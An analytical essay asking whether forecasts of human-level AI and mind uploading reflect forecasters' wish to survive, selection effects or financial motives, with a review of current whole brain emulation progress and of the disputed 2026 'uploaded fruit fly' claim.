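As predicted dates get closer, the weak version of the law becomes useless as a test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Anyone in the first group who is still under 70 fits the weak version automatically. The strong version fits such forecasts very badly, because a 30-year-old who wanted AI to arrive just in time to save him could have predicted a date in the 2070s.

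### Tests closer to uploading

All of these tests concern AI, while Maes's chart showed dates for uploading. AI Impacts points out that the difference matters because the supposed motive is the wish to avoid death. Uploading would satisfy that wish directly, unlike human-level AI, so the law could hold for uploading even if it fails for AI.

The inequality *H* + *a* + *b* < *D* shows how a bias might escape the first kind of test. Suppose a man expects to die in 2060 and believes that uploading will take fifteen years once human-level AI exists. If his wish to survive biases his forecast, he will predict human-level AI in about 2045. A woman with the same bias and expected year of death who allows only two years for uploading will predict it in about 2058. Both predict that uploading will arrive near the end of their lives, but a count of AI forecasts that fall within five years of the predictor's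 death would include only hers.

Wishful thinking should show up much more reliably in the correlation with age. If the man were ten years older and still allowed a fifteen-year lag, he would have to put human-level AI in about 2035. Whatever lag forecasters assume, older ones must name earlier dates to be uploaded in time, unless they also assume shorter lags. The tiny correlation that AI Impacts found is therefore better evidence about wishful dates than the 22% is. But it covers everyone who made a prediction, and many of them may never have wanted to be uploaded. If only one forecaster in ten had the motive, the slope would be about −0.1, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 55.

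Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) come closer to Maes's subject in *What are memories made of?*, a survey of 312 neuroscientists about memory, brain preservation and whole brain emulation. The median date given for emulating a human was about 2125, so at least half of those who gave a date chose one they have almost no chance of living to see. Even the weak version of the law fails for this group, though most of them had no known stake in being uploaded.

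The analysis compared age with many of the answers. Older respondents gave lower odds that a well-preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some of its memories. The rank correlation, which compares people's order by age with their order by answer, was −0.23. If fear of death made people credulous about ways around it, one would expect older respondents to give higher odds, since they have more reason to hope that preservation works. The correlation is modest and may reflect generational differences in training rather than age itself.

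This result, however, concerns odds rather than dates. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also included each person's date for human emulation in the analysis, but they do not say whether older neuroscientists expected emulation sooner. They put the full set of responses online, so anyone could check. The answers are coarse, since people had to choose from years ten or more apart, and after 2095 the next choice was 2125. A slope of −1 should still be visible, because a 35-year-old who followed the law would choose 2065 or 2075 and a 65-year-old would choose 2035 or 2045.

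People who work on preserving brains have a more obvious stake. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) asked 22 of them when someone would first publish a credible account of freezing a human patient and reviving them to a long and healthy life. Of the 19 who gave a date by which they thought this had a 50% chance of happening, 15 chose the period from 2070 to 2100 or earlier, but only a minority expected it within 25 years. Asked for a date by which they were 90% sure it would happen, 14 of 20 answered after 2100 or never.

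A practitioner who was 50 in 2025 would turn 80 in 2055, before most of the group expected a proven method to exist, so these dates don't look chosen to fall within the predictors' own lifetimes. McKenzie and colleagues warn that people in the field are probably more optimistic than scientists in general, which makes the late dates more striking. But people who plan to have their own brains preserved have less need of an early date, so this group may lack the motive that the law requires. With 22 people and no reported link to age, the survey also can't show whether the older ones were more hopeful.

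### How to settle it

The missing evidence is a set of predicted uploading dates from people who want to be uploaded, together with their ages. A researcher could collect it in a single survey, asking each person for their year of birth, the age they expect to reach without any new technology, and whether they have arranged to have their brain preserved. Each person would also give the date by which they think human-level AI is as likely as not to arrive, and do the same for superintelligence and uploading. The researcher would ask the same questions in the same month of a second group with similar knowledge of AI and neuroscience but no wish to be uploaded.

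The hope of being uploaded can be tested by measuring the slope of the predicted uploading date against the forecaster's year of birth, separately for those who want uploading and for the rest. If forecasters judge only the evidence, the slope should be about 0 in both groups. If the strong version of the law is true, it should be about 1 among those who want uploading, because someone born ten years later would give a date ten years later, and close to 0 among the rest. Comparing the groups matters because older and younger forecasters may differ for reasons unrelated to hope. For instance, older forecasters may remember more failed predictions, and the resulting doubt would affect both groups alike.

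Limiting the survey to people who hope to be uploaded could make predicted dates appear to follow lifespans even if nobody's forecast was biased. Suppose people's predicted dates are spread evenly between 2030 and 2130, regardless of age. A 70-year-old who will die in 2036 can hope to be uploaded only if he predicts an earlier date, so the hopeful 70-year-olds will have an average date of about 2033. A 30-year-old who will die in 2076 can hope with any date before then, so the hopeful 30-year-olds will average about 2053. A chart of hopeful people would therefore show the old expecting uploading twenty years sooner than the young. Maes's chart may have had this flaw, since colleagues who thought uploading would come too late for them had less reason to make public predictions about it. The survey should select participants by asking whether they would accept the procedure if it existed, not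 whether they expect to have it.

Under the earlier assumptions about how widely ages and dates vary, a study of about 50 people would have a good chance of detecting the strong version. Detecting a slope half that size would take about 190 people. Showing that people who want uploading have this smaller slope and others don't would take about 385 in each group.

Surveying the same people again some years later would add a check that a single survey can't provide. A forecaster who bases his date for uploading on when he expects to die should keep roughly the same date as he ages, unless he comes to expect a longer life. One who always says "twenty years" will give a date one year later every year. Forecasters who follow the evidence should change their dates when the evidence changes, and the old and the young should move theirs in the same direction. Researchers already run panels like this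 for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave of a panel that began in 2025, and researchers could add questions about age, uploading and the wish for it without setting up a new panel. A separate survey would also be affordable. At the $50 that Grace and colleagues offered, rewards for 770 people would come to $38,500.

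## Whether hope or selection bends the forecasts

The wish to survive could make forecasts too early without creating a link between a forecaster's age and the date they predict. Suppose the evidence points to human-level AI in 2060, and everyone who hopes to live forever predicts it fifteen years sooner. A hopeful 30-year-old and a hopeful 70-year-old would both say 2045. A graph of their waiting times against age would be flat, much as in the age tests, despite this bias.

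Forecasts can also skew early without anyone deceiving themselves. People who already expect AI soon are more likely to work in the field, and researchers who predict early dates may be more likely to publish their forecasts. These selection effects differ from motivated reasoning, in which people believe in an early date because they want to live.

Selection alone could make published forecasts much earlier, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 well-informed people have honest forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI spread evenly from 2030 to 2130, with a median of 2080. If only those who expect it before 2080 go to work on AI, the median in the field is 2055. If only the half of that group with the earlier dates publish, the median published forecast is about 2042. That is about 38 years earlier than the median for all 1,000, even though nobody has changed their mind or thought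 about their own death.

Asking people who did not choose the field or volunteer a prediction can correct for selection, but asking more people does not correct for motivated reasoning if they all want to live.

### Who goes into the field

According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, a person's forecast depends on what they know about AI and how optimistic they are about technology in general. Optimists are more likely to enter AI research, and people who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to work on it directly. Experts should therefore give earlier dates than equally well-informed people picked at random.

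AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares predictions made since 2000, using the later version of Armstrong and Sotala's collection.

| Group | Predictions | Median date for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| People working on human-level AI | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 |

People working directly on human-level AI were thus about two decades more optimistic than their colleagues. The gap was only about five years between the most optimistic members of the two groups, but at least sixty between the least optimistic. Selection would produce this pattern, because people who think human-level AI is a century away seldom choose to work on it. If hope had taken the same number of years off everyone's forecast, the gap would be about the same for the most and least optimistic members. With so few people, though,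 the extremes depend on one or two forecasts each. Even the gap between the medians could be due to chance. If dates within each group had a standard deviation of 30 years, chance would produce a gap of 18 years or more in either direction about one time in five.

Expertise could also explain the difference. People who work on human-level AI may know more about which methods are promising and which obstacles researchers have already overcome. AI Impacts accepts that this is hard to rule out, and later forecasts make it more plausible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median date on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus uses an easier definition of human-level AI than many researchers do, but its much wider group of forecasters has arrived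 at roughly the date that the specialists were giving years before.

That 37-year shift between 2020 and 2026 also counts against the view that early dates come mainly from fear of death, since people's fear of dying did not grow enough in those years to explain it. Either the evidence changed forecasters' minds or different people joined the site.

If the gap is entirely due to selection, most of the error is in the specialists' forecasts, because there are fewer specialists. Suppose one AI researcher in ten works on human-level AI, and these specialists' average date is 18 years earlier than the other researchers'. The average for all AI researchers is then 16.2 years later than the specialists' and only 1.8 years earlier than the others'. AI Impacts treats the gaps between groups as a rough upper limit on the bias, since differences in knowledge probably explain part of them.

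Specialists can know more than outsiders and still be too optimistic. In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, Tichy (2002) examined two large surveys in which German and Austrian experts assessed future technologies. He concluded that the experts who rated their own knowledge highest were the most over-optimistic, because they were involved in the work and underestimated how hard it is to put inventions into practice and get people to use them. Experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or government. The bias was also stronger for the least pioneering innovations and for changes in organisation. Few people expect organisational changes to extend their lives, so professional enthusiasm can produce early dates without any hope of personal survival.

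People who have not selected themselves into AI research also give early dates. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of American adults in which the median guess was two years for AGI and five for superintelligence. But the medians leave out everyone who said "never", which makes the public look more optimistic than it is. Respondents also put "human-level artificial intelligence" five years away, three years later than AGI, although many researchers use the two terms for the same thing. Many respondents were probably guessing.

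### Who publishes a date

A researcher who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than one who expects it in a hundred, and publishers have more reason to buy the book. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 researchers expect it within ten years and half of them write books, while only 2% of the other 950 do. Then 25 of the 44 books will predict human-level AI within ten years, though only 5% of the researchers expect it that soon.

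AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* says that record-keeping can also distort the picture. An early version of the collection included Kurzweil's bet that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, but not the opposing prediction of Mitchell Kapor, who bet against him. It also included several predictions of "70 years" from a group who had apparently had to choose between within 70 years, much later, and never. The collectors recorded the first answer as a date and ignored the other two, so the question largely determined the forecast. AI Impacts has since tried to correct such errors.

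Surveys should suffer less from these problems because they are quick to fill in and usually anonymous. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements and estimated, very roughly, that the median date in public statements was less than a decade earlier. This bias is too small to turn a forecast of 2100 into one of 2040. Some bias also pushes towards later dates, because people like to state opinions that they think others do not hold, and a prediction of "never" can be as striking as "next year".

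Professional caution may keep some early dates out of print. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey on digital minds, meaning computers with experiences of their own. Experts in AI research and policy gave a median probability of 50% that such minds would exist by 2040, but when asked to guess their own group's median, they guessed 32% on average. Perhaps experts who expect early dates keep quiet about them, in which case published forecasts are later than private ones and should be corrected to earlier dates. Or perhaps those experts were more likely to take part in the survey and the respondents did not allow for this, in which case the survey's forecast should be corrected to a later date.

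### What psychologists have measured

To show motivated reasoning, a study would have to connect people's wish to survive with the dates they give. No published study seems to have connected fear of death with forecasts of AI or uploading. Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, call psychological research on the singularity "virtually nonexistent". They asked 159 Americans how they felt about AI surpassing human intelligence and improving itself, but not when they expected it or whether they feared death. Older people felt slightly less positive (a rank correlation of −0.19), the opposite of what one would expect if approaching death made people place their hopes in the singularity.

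More is known about attitudes to uploading. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, gave 1,007 people a story about a scientist who uploads himself by the gradual method, using tiny robots. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside a computer. Participants then rated the morality of his decision on a scale from 1 to 7. The average approval was:

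- 4.58 among people who believed that nothing survives death;
- 4.21 among people who were unsure;
- 3.91 among people who believed in some kind of afterlife.

Participants who felt that their lives mattered in the larger scheme of things also approved less of mind uploading, though the correlation was weak (−0.19). In an earlier study, Laakasuo and other colleagues found more approval among people who were more anxious about death. This fits the idea that uploading appeals to people who have no other answer to death.

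The study does not show that the appeal of uploading affects anyone's forecast. The participants were members of the public judging whether a man had acted rightly, and nobody asked them when uploading might be possible. Someone who approves of uploading could still expect it later than someone who finds it appalling.

Even as a study of approval, the result has more than one explanation. The average non-believer scored only slightly above the midpoint of the scale, and much of the difference may come from religious objections rather than from non-believers wanting to live longer. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that some believers saw the scientist's act as a kind of suicide, or thought he had taken over God's right to decide when people die. The analysis was also exploratory, meaning they had not registered it before collecting the data.

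A survey about cryonics comes closer to the question because it covered beliefs about whether a technology would work. *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation* (Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra, 2021) analysed 1,478 responses. People who wanted a much longer life were more likely to agree that cryopreservation had "a good chance" of working (correlation of about 0.21). Fear of death had almost no correlation with interest in cryopreservation (0.03), but people who feared death more had more worries about the procedure, for example that it would hurt.

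Critics who accuse singularitarians of being terrified of death may therefore be wrong about the emotion involved. Respondents who wanted more life were more likely to believe cryopreservation would work, but fear of death was not correlated with wanting to be cryopreserved. The correlation between wanting more life and believing in cryopreservation was only 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in people's answers. The influence could also run either way, since someone who concludes that revival is likely has good reason to look forward to it. And the correlation concerns whether cryopreservation will work, not when revival will be possible, for which the respondents' median guess was 40 years.

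An experiment could separate the effect of hope from that of selection. Researchers could ask half the participants to think about their own deaths, then give everyone the same technical evidence and ask when they expect uploading and an advance with no bearing on their survival, such as a crewed landing on Mars. If thinking about death led to earlier dates only for uploading, the wish to live would be the likely cause.

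### Early dates from people who fear AI

Hope of survival is a poor explanation for early dates from people who expect AI to kill them. Yudkowsky, who wants a ban on superintelligence, is the best-known of many examples. In February 2026, 59 people prominent in work on catastrophic risks gave a median date of 2033 for AI that could do over 90% of jobs, and a median chance of 25% that humanity would die out or permanently lose control of its future by 2100. Those who gave earlier dates tended to think the danger greater, though the correlation was weak.

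A person who thinks advanced AI will probably kill her has a motive to believe it is far off. If she still predicts it will arrive in 2033, critics cannot explain her forecast as wishful thinking.

This argument works best for people who are nearly certain of disaster. Someone who puts the risk at 25% may still hope for a very long life if disaster is avoided. Fearful forecasters are also a selected group, because a person who expects human-level AI in 2150 is unlikely to spend a career warning about it. They also form their views in contact with hopeful people. *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism*, a study based on fieldwork, found both hope and despair among transhumanists and groups focused on superintelligence. Some pessimists may have taken their dates from optimists and changed only the expected outcome.

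People also place disasters within their own lifetimes when AI is not the main subject. PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* describes a study in which nearly one in three participants believed the world would end before they died. One of the researchers told the German broadcaster DW that people with this belief regard climate change, pandemics and AI as more severe threats than others do. The prevalence of the belief is consistent with Kelly's suggestion that people struggle to imagine the world after their own deaths. But nonreligious participants felt the end was further away, so the tendency may be weaker among the mostly secular people who write about AI.

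The pessimists show that a forecaster can reach an early date without hoping to be saved by AI, but hopeful forecasters could still be biased. A fair test would compare hopeful and fearful people who had the same training and who took up the subject before forming a view on when AI would arrive. If the hopeful group still gave earlier dates, wishful thinking would be a much stronger explanation.

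### Money, careers and the sceptics' motives

Money gives many forecasters a more immediate reason to predict that advanced AI will arrive soon. Sarma and colleagues observe that the firms investing most heavily often make the boldest claims about timing. A bold forecast helps a company raise money, and the company's spending then makes the forecast look credible. Much of the evidence about how much AI is speeding up AI research also comes from employees of these firms, who have reasons to emphasise the speed-up.

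Heavy spending suggests that executives take the possibility that advanced AI will arrive soon seriously, because they lose money if they are wrong, but they need not think it likely. A company that sees a 10% chance of a $2 trillion prize could rationally spend up to $200 billion pursuing it, and might spend even more if it feared that a rival would get there first.

Financial motives and the wish to survive would bias forecasts towards different dates. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who is in his early forties, predicted in January 2026 that AI would perform at the level of a Nobel laureate across several fields within one or two years. For his own survival, AI arriving in the 2040s would do almost as well, but an investor deciding this year cares a great deal whether it is two years away or twenty. Very short forecasts from young founders therefore look more like salesmanship, or sincere confidence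 in their own products, than fear of death. A forecaster with elderly parents, though, might have a personal reason to want AI within a few years.

Career incentives have a similar effect on people who have nothing to sell. A safety researcher who expects human-level AI in 2030 has a more urgent case for funding than one who expects it in 2090. This gives even pessimists a motive to predict early dates, though it hardly explains those who issued warnings when it brought little money or prestige.

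Sceptics have motives too. A professor who has spent thirty years on another approach loses standing if large neural networks reach human-level intelligence without it. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has a professional stake in the failure of today's language models, because he argues that they cannot reach human-level intelligence and has proposed a different design. Yet in 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. That is not a particularly late date, and it shows how little one can infer about a person's forecast from his interests.

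Some people may doubt uploading because doubt is more comfortable. A man of 75 who thinks uploading will arrive in 2060 has to accept that he will narrowly miss it, a regret he avoids if he thinks it impossible. Religious commitments can also encourage doubt. Laakasuo and colleagues cite research in which very religious people considered medical immortality less plausible than less religious people did. Anyone who discounts Kurzweil's forecasts because Kurzweil wants to live should be equally ready to discount the doubts of a sceptic who has accepted death.

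### How far a biased forecast should move a listener

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a forecast is worth when the forecaster has a motive. When a forecaster says that uploading will come within his lifetime, the listener should update as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance he would say so if it were true) / (chance he would say so if it were false).

Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that uploading will arrive within a particular forecaster's lifetime. The table compares a careful forecaster with one who would say "within my lifetime" almost regardless of the evidence. All the numbers are invented.

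| Forecaster | Says "within my lifetime" if true | Says it if false | Listener's belief after hearing it | Listener's belief after hearing "not in my lifetime" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70% | 20% | 47% | 9% |
| Hopeful | 95% | 90% | 21% | 11% |

The careful forecaster's prediction more than doubles the listener's estimate, while the hopeful forecaster's raises it by one percentage point. The hopeful forecast would lower the estimate only if the forecaster were more likely to say "within my lifetime" when it was false than when it was true, and wishful thinking does not make people reliably wrong.

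If the hopeful forecaster admits that uploading will come too late for him, the listener's estimate of the chance that it will arrive in time should fall from 20% to 11%, because he would rarely admit this.

In practice, the listener seldom knows which kind of forecaster she is hearing. If she thinks the two kinds are equally likely, hearing "within my lifetime" should raise her estimate from 20% to about 27%. Hearing it from ten forecasters she knows to be hopeful should raise her estimate from 20% to 30% if each weighed the evidence separately, but only to close to 21% if all ten just read the same book.

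Even honest forecasts can be uninformative because of how they come to be published. Among thousands of researchers with different views, a few will sincerely expect uploading within their lifetimes, and one of them will probably write a book about it whether or not uploading is that close. A reader should therefore not change her estimate merely because the book exists. She has to judge its arguments, which depend on how far brain scanning and emulation still have to go.

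## Whether uploading is within reach of people now alive

Nobody has yet emulated any animal's brain, not even that of a worm with 302 neurons. But laboratories have become much better at some of the steps involved, and specialists' estimates for the first human emulation now range from the late 2040s to well into the next century. Someone who is 50 in 2026 has a good chance of living to the earliest of those dates but almost no chance of reaching the middle of the range.

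### The 2008 roadmap

In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, concluded that emulating a human brain should be possible before the middle of the century if modelling the electrical behaviour of neurons was enough. They expected the main obstacles to be computing power and funding for large scanning facilities.

People who hope to survive by uploading need an emulation of their brain, which has to produce the same outputs as the brain through the same internal causes. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve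 the memory or report that it was gone.

Seventeen years after the roadmap, the main barrier is now a shortage of good experimental data rather than hardware or algorithms, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the newer report.

### Preserving and scanning the brain

Preservation is the step closest to working. In aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, technicians pump a fixative through the brain's blood vessels to lock its molecules in place, then store the brain at very low temperature. The method won prizes from the Brain Preservation Foundation for a rabbit brain in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018, after examiners checked samples from across each brain to see whether they could follow nerve fibres without a break. As of 2025, no one had shown the same quality across a whole human brain. McKenzie and colleagues surveyed people who work on preservation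 that year, and every respondent put the chance of someone doing so by 2040 at 50% or higher.

Scanning has advanced furthest in small animals. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, for several worms and for adult fruit flies, which have about 140,000 neurons. In mice, the largest dense map covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. It took more than 150 scientists over seven years, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain. Researchers had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells they identified in it.

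Checking is slow because people have to find the places where the software that traces neurons through the images has cut one neuron in two or joined two together. Checking a single mouse neuron can take forty hours. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for checking, and might take 17 years.

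Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, remembers finding the idea of brain emulation absurd when he read those figures. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, now thinks a mouse map could take about five years and $100 million. He gives three reasons:

- Expansion microscopy swells the tissue to as much as twenty times its normal size with a polymer like the one in nappies, so that ordinary light microscopes can make out synapses.
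- Protein "barcodes" give each neuron its own combination of colours, which makes it easier to follow.
- PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google, cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

These advances make a mouse connectome in the 2030s plausible, but nobody is close to finishing one. The main American programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a whole one by 2033. NIH's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)* still invites proposals to develop the technology, with a deadline in February 2027. The programme also plans a lower-resolution map of the human brain, according to the BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. That map would help neuroscientists, but it would not be detailed enough to copy anyone's mind.

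A human brain is more than a thousand times larger than a mouse's. Schons estimates by simple extrapolation that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions. The raw images would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes, although new methods can compress such images up to 128-fold.

### Turning a map into a working brain

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each one responds or how it changes with experience. Electron microscopes reveal the shape of a synapse but very little about the molecules in it, which partly determine what the synapse does. Expansion microscopy can label some of these molecules, a few at a time.

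A map of a brain's wiring leaves out much of what is needed to emulate it, as the worm *C. elegans* shows. Biologists published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, and forty years later the best models reproduce its crawling but can't learn. Schons replies that the worm is an unfair test, because its head swings so quickly that microscopes lose track of the neurons. He is probably right that the worm is harder to record than its size suggests, but the example is still evidence against expecting a human emulation soon after a human map.

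Modellers fill the gap with recordings of living neurons, which they use to set the numbers in their equations. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. In the worm, the most anyone has recorded is about half, for a few minutes. In mice, researchers can record about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain, about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would take 17 trillion measurements a second.

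Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will record a whole mammalian brain in this way for the foreseeable future, because light scatters in deep tissue and electrodes damage it. They propose to learn from flies and fish how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, then apply what they learn to larger brains that researchers can map but not fully record. Uploading depends almost entirely on this plan, since nobody can record from a brain already in storage. Schons calls the approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

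Learning is a further problem because most brain models keep the connections between neurons fixed, so they can respond to a stimulus but can't form a memory. Researchers poorly understand how synapses change over hours and days, and the microscopes that show a synapse in full detail destroy it, so they can't be used to follow one synapse as it changes. An upload without these changes might recognise the person's children but forget a conversation with them as soon as it ended.

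Computing, a concern in the roadmap, is less of an obstacle. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. They simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed. The wiring was mostly guesswork based on an MRI scan of one of the researchers, and each neuron had several times fewer synapses than a real one. The experiment therefore showed much more about computing capacity than about how brains work.

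*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on LessWrong, estimates that a fairly realistic emulation running at normal speed would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to hold its synapses in memory. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, running one person would cost about $350 million a year. Prices will fall, but early uploads would be extremely expensive both to make and to run.

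### The fly that a company said it had uploaded

In March 2026 the chief executive of Eon Systems, a brain emulation start-up, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly", a claim that millions of people saw. A video showed a virtual fly walking towards slices of banana, stopping to clean dust off its antennae, and eating, while a digital brain flickered beside it.

The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Eon joined a published model of the fly's brain to a published model of its body. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons, and activity spreads through the brain model's wiring diagram for 15 milliseconds. The program then reads a handful of the thousand or more neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body and turns their activity into instructions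 for the body model, such as "go forward" or "groom". The body moves, the fly senses something new, and the cycle repeats.

The body model could already walk, because its makers had trained it to imitate real flies. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique, points out that in a living fly about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn commands into leg movements, and that Eon modelled none of them. A short script that made the simulated fly groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. Eon acknowledges that its engineers chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, that the visual activity on display was "somewhat decorative", and that learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

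Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want uploading to succeed. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body with built-in skills can make even random signals look like behaviour. The foundation says a real test would compare activity inside the model with activity inside a living fly, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular.

Biologists at the University of Washington made a similar point in *The digital sphinx*. They connected the wiring diagram of a worm, which has no legs, to a virtual fly and trained a network to link the two, and the fly walked. Reviewers for eLife agreed with the warning but wanted controls, such as a version with the worm's wiring shuffled. One suggested that the worm's natural rhythms might have helped. Eon's set-up also differed in using hand-chosen links instead of a trained network. The experiment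 shows that lifelike movement is poor evidence of emulation, but it does not rule out a role for the fly's wiring.

The brain model Eon borrowed provides better evidence that wiring matters. Philip Shiu, who also worked on Eon's fly and on the 2025 report, published it with colleagues in 2024. The model predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which take part in grooming, using the wiring and a guess at whether each synapse excites or inhibits. Responding to sugar and grooming are instincts that all fruit flies share. Nobody has yet used a wiring diagram to work out something that one particular fly had learned, which would be much closer to what uploading requires.

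### What specialists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists in 2024 when someone would first emulate a worm, a mouse and a human. The table lists their median answers alongside the dates given by Schons and Kurzweil.

| Forecast | Worm, fly or fish | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 10% chance | 2035 | 2045 | 2075 |
| The same survey, 50% chance | 2045 | 2065 | 2125 |
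| The same survey, 90% chance | 2055 | 2095 | 2200 |
| Schons, optimistic | About 2029 to 2034 | 2030s | Late 2040s |
| Schons, with his allowance for delay | Not given | 2040s | Late 2060s to late 2090s |
| Kurzweil | Not given | Not given | End of the 2030s |

Under the survey's demanding definition, an emulation had to behave indistinguishably from the particular brain it was based on. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because modellers will combine data from many people, and he considers transferring one person's identity a further, more speculative step. This difference probably explains part of the gap between his date, the late 2040s, and the survey's, 2125, and it means that his earlier date would not help anyone who hopes to be uploaded. His budget also looks optimistic, because he allows tens of billions of dollars for the first human emulation, which is less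 than his own extrapolated cost for the first human connectome.

The neuroscientists were less sure that preservation keeps what matters. Their median estimate was a 40% chance that someone could in theory use an animal's well-preserved brain to build an emulation with the animal's long-term memories, using recordings only from other members of its species. The median rose to 62% with recordings from the same animal before it died. For the easier task of decoding at least some memories, the median was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few of them gave an estimate near the median.

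About 70% agreed that long-term memories are stored mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. But a majority also thought a scan would have to record the types and locations of at least some individual molecules, which the maps made so far mostly don't do.

Only 12.1% of the invited specialists in memory storage responded to the survey, as did 7.3% of the much larger group invited from a computational neuroscience conference. Of the 312 respondents, only 230 finished it. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory and offered payment, which should have limited self-selection by people with strong views about uploading.

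The researchers have a stake in the subject. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote a book with "we should abolish death" in its subtitle, Emil Kendziorra runs a company that sells cryopreservation, and Andrew McKenzie works for a brain preservation organisation. They might want the 40% figure to be high, but they have no obvious reason to want early dates for emulation, because a long wait gives people a reason to buy storage.

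Kendziorra and McKenzie also co-wrote the 2025 survey of 22 preservation practitioners, so the two surveys are not fully independent. The practitioners gave an average probability of 62% that emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025. Rebuilding the brain with molecular machines came second at 53%. The question was about "any people", so a single well-preserved patient would be enough to make the prediction true, and these figures are not the odds for a typical customer.

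*Futures with Digital Minds* gives much earlier dates, but they are for any computer with experiences of its own, not specifically for uploads. Its 67 experts gave a median probability of 20% that such a computer would exist by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. They thought the first ones would most likely be machine-learning systems rather than simulated brains, and such a system would not carry anybody's memories.

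Forecasts about brain mapping have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. The Blue Brain project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and the European Union later spent about €1 billion on related goals, several of which proved harder than expected. BioEdge's *Mind the gap* quotes the neuroscientist Kenneth Miller, who wrote about ten years ago that his "wild guess" was that mapping a whole human brain would take centuries. That now looks too pessimistic for mapping, though not necessarily for uploading. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away.

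### People aged 30, 50 and 70

A man of 70 can expect to live another 13.7 years on average and a woman of 70 another 16, according to the Florida Department of Children and Families' *Life Expectancy Table*, which reprints Social Security figures for 2021. The pandemic made 2021 an unusually deadly year. Life expectancy at birth for American men rose from 73.5 years in 2021 to 75.8 in 2023, according to the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*.

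The next table uses the same rough rule as the earlier calculation about Kurzweil: an American man's yearly risk of death is 5% at 78 and doubles every eight years. The rule gives a man of 70 about 14 more years, close to the official figures. Women's chances are somewhat better.

| Age in 2026 | Chance of living to 2048 | Chance of living to 2075 | Chance of living to 2125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95% | 54% | None |
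| 50 | 75% | 3% | None |
| 70 | 19% | None | None |

Even the 30-year-old would have to live to 129 to reach the neuroscientists' median date. He has about a 50% chance of living to 2075, but the neuroscientists estimate only a 10% chance that anyone will have emulated a human by then.

One way to combine the two kinds of uncertainty is to assume that the chance of a human emulation is zero until 2045, by which time the same neuroscientists gave even a mouse emulation only a 10% chance, and then rises steadily to 10% in 2075 and 50% in 2125. On that assumption, the chance of living to see the first human emulation is about 12% for the man of 30, 4% for the man of 50 and less than 1% for the man of 70.

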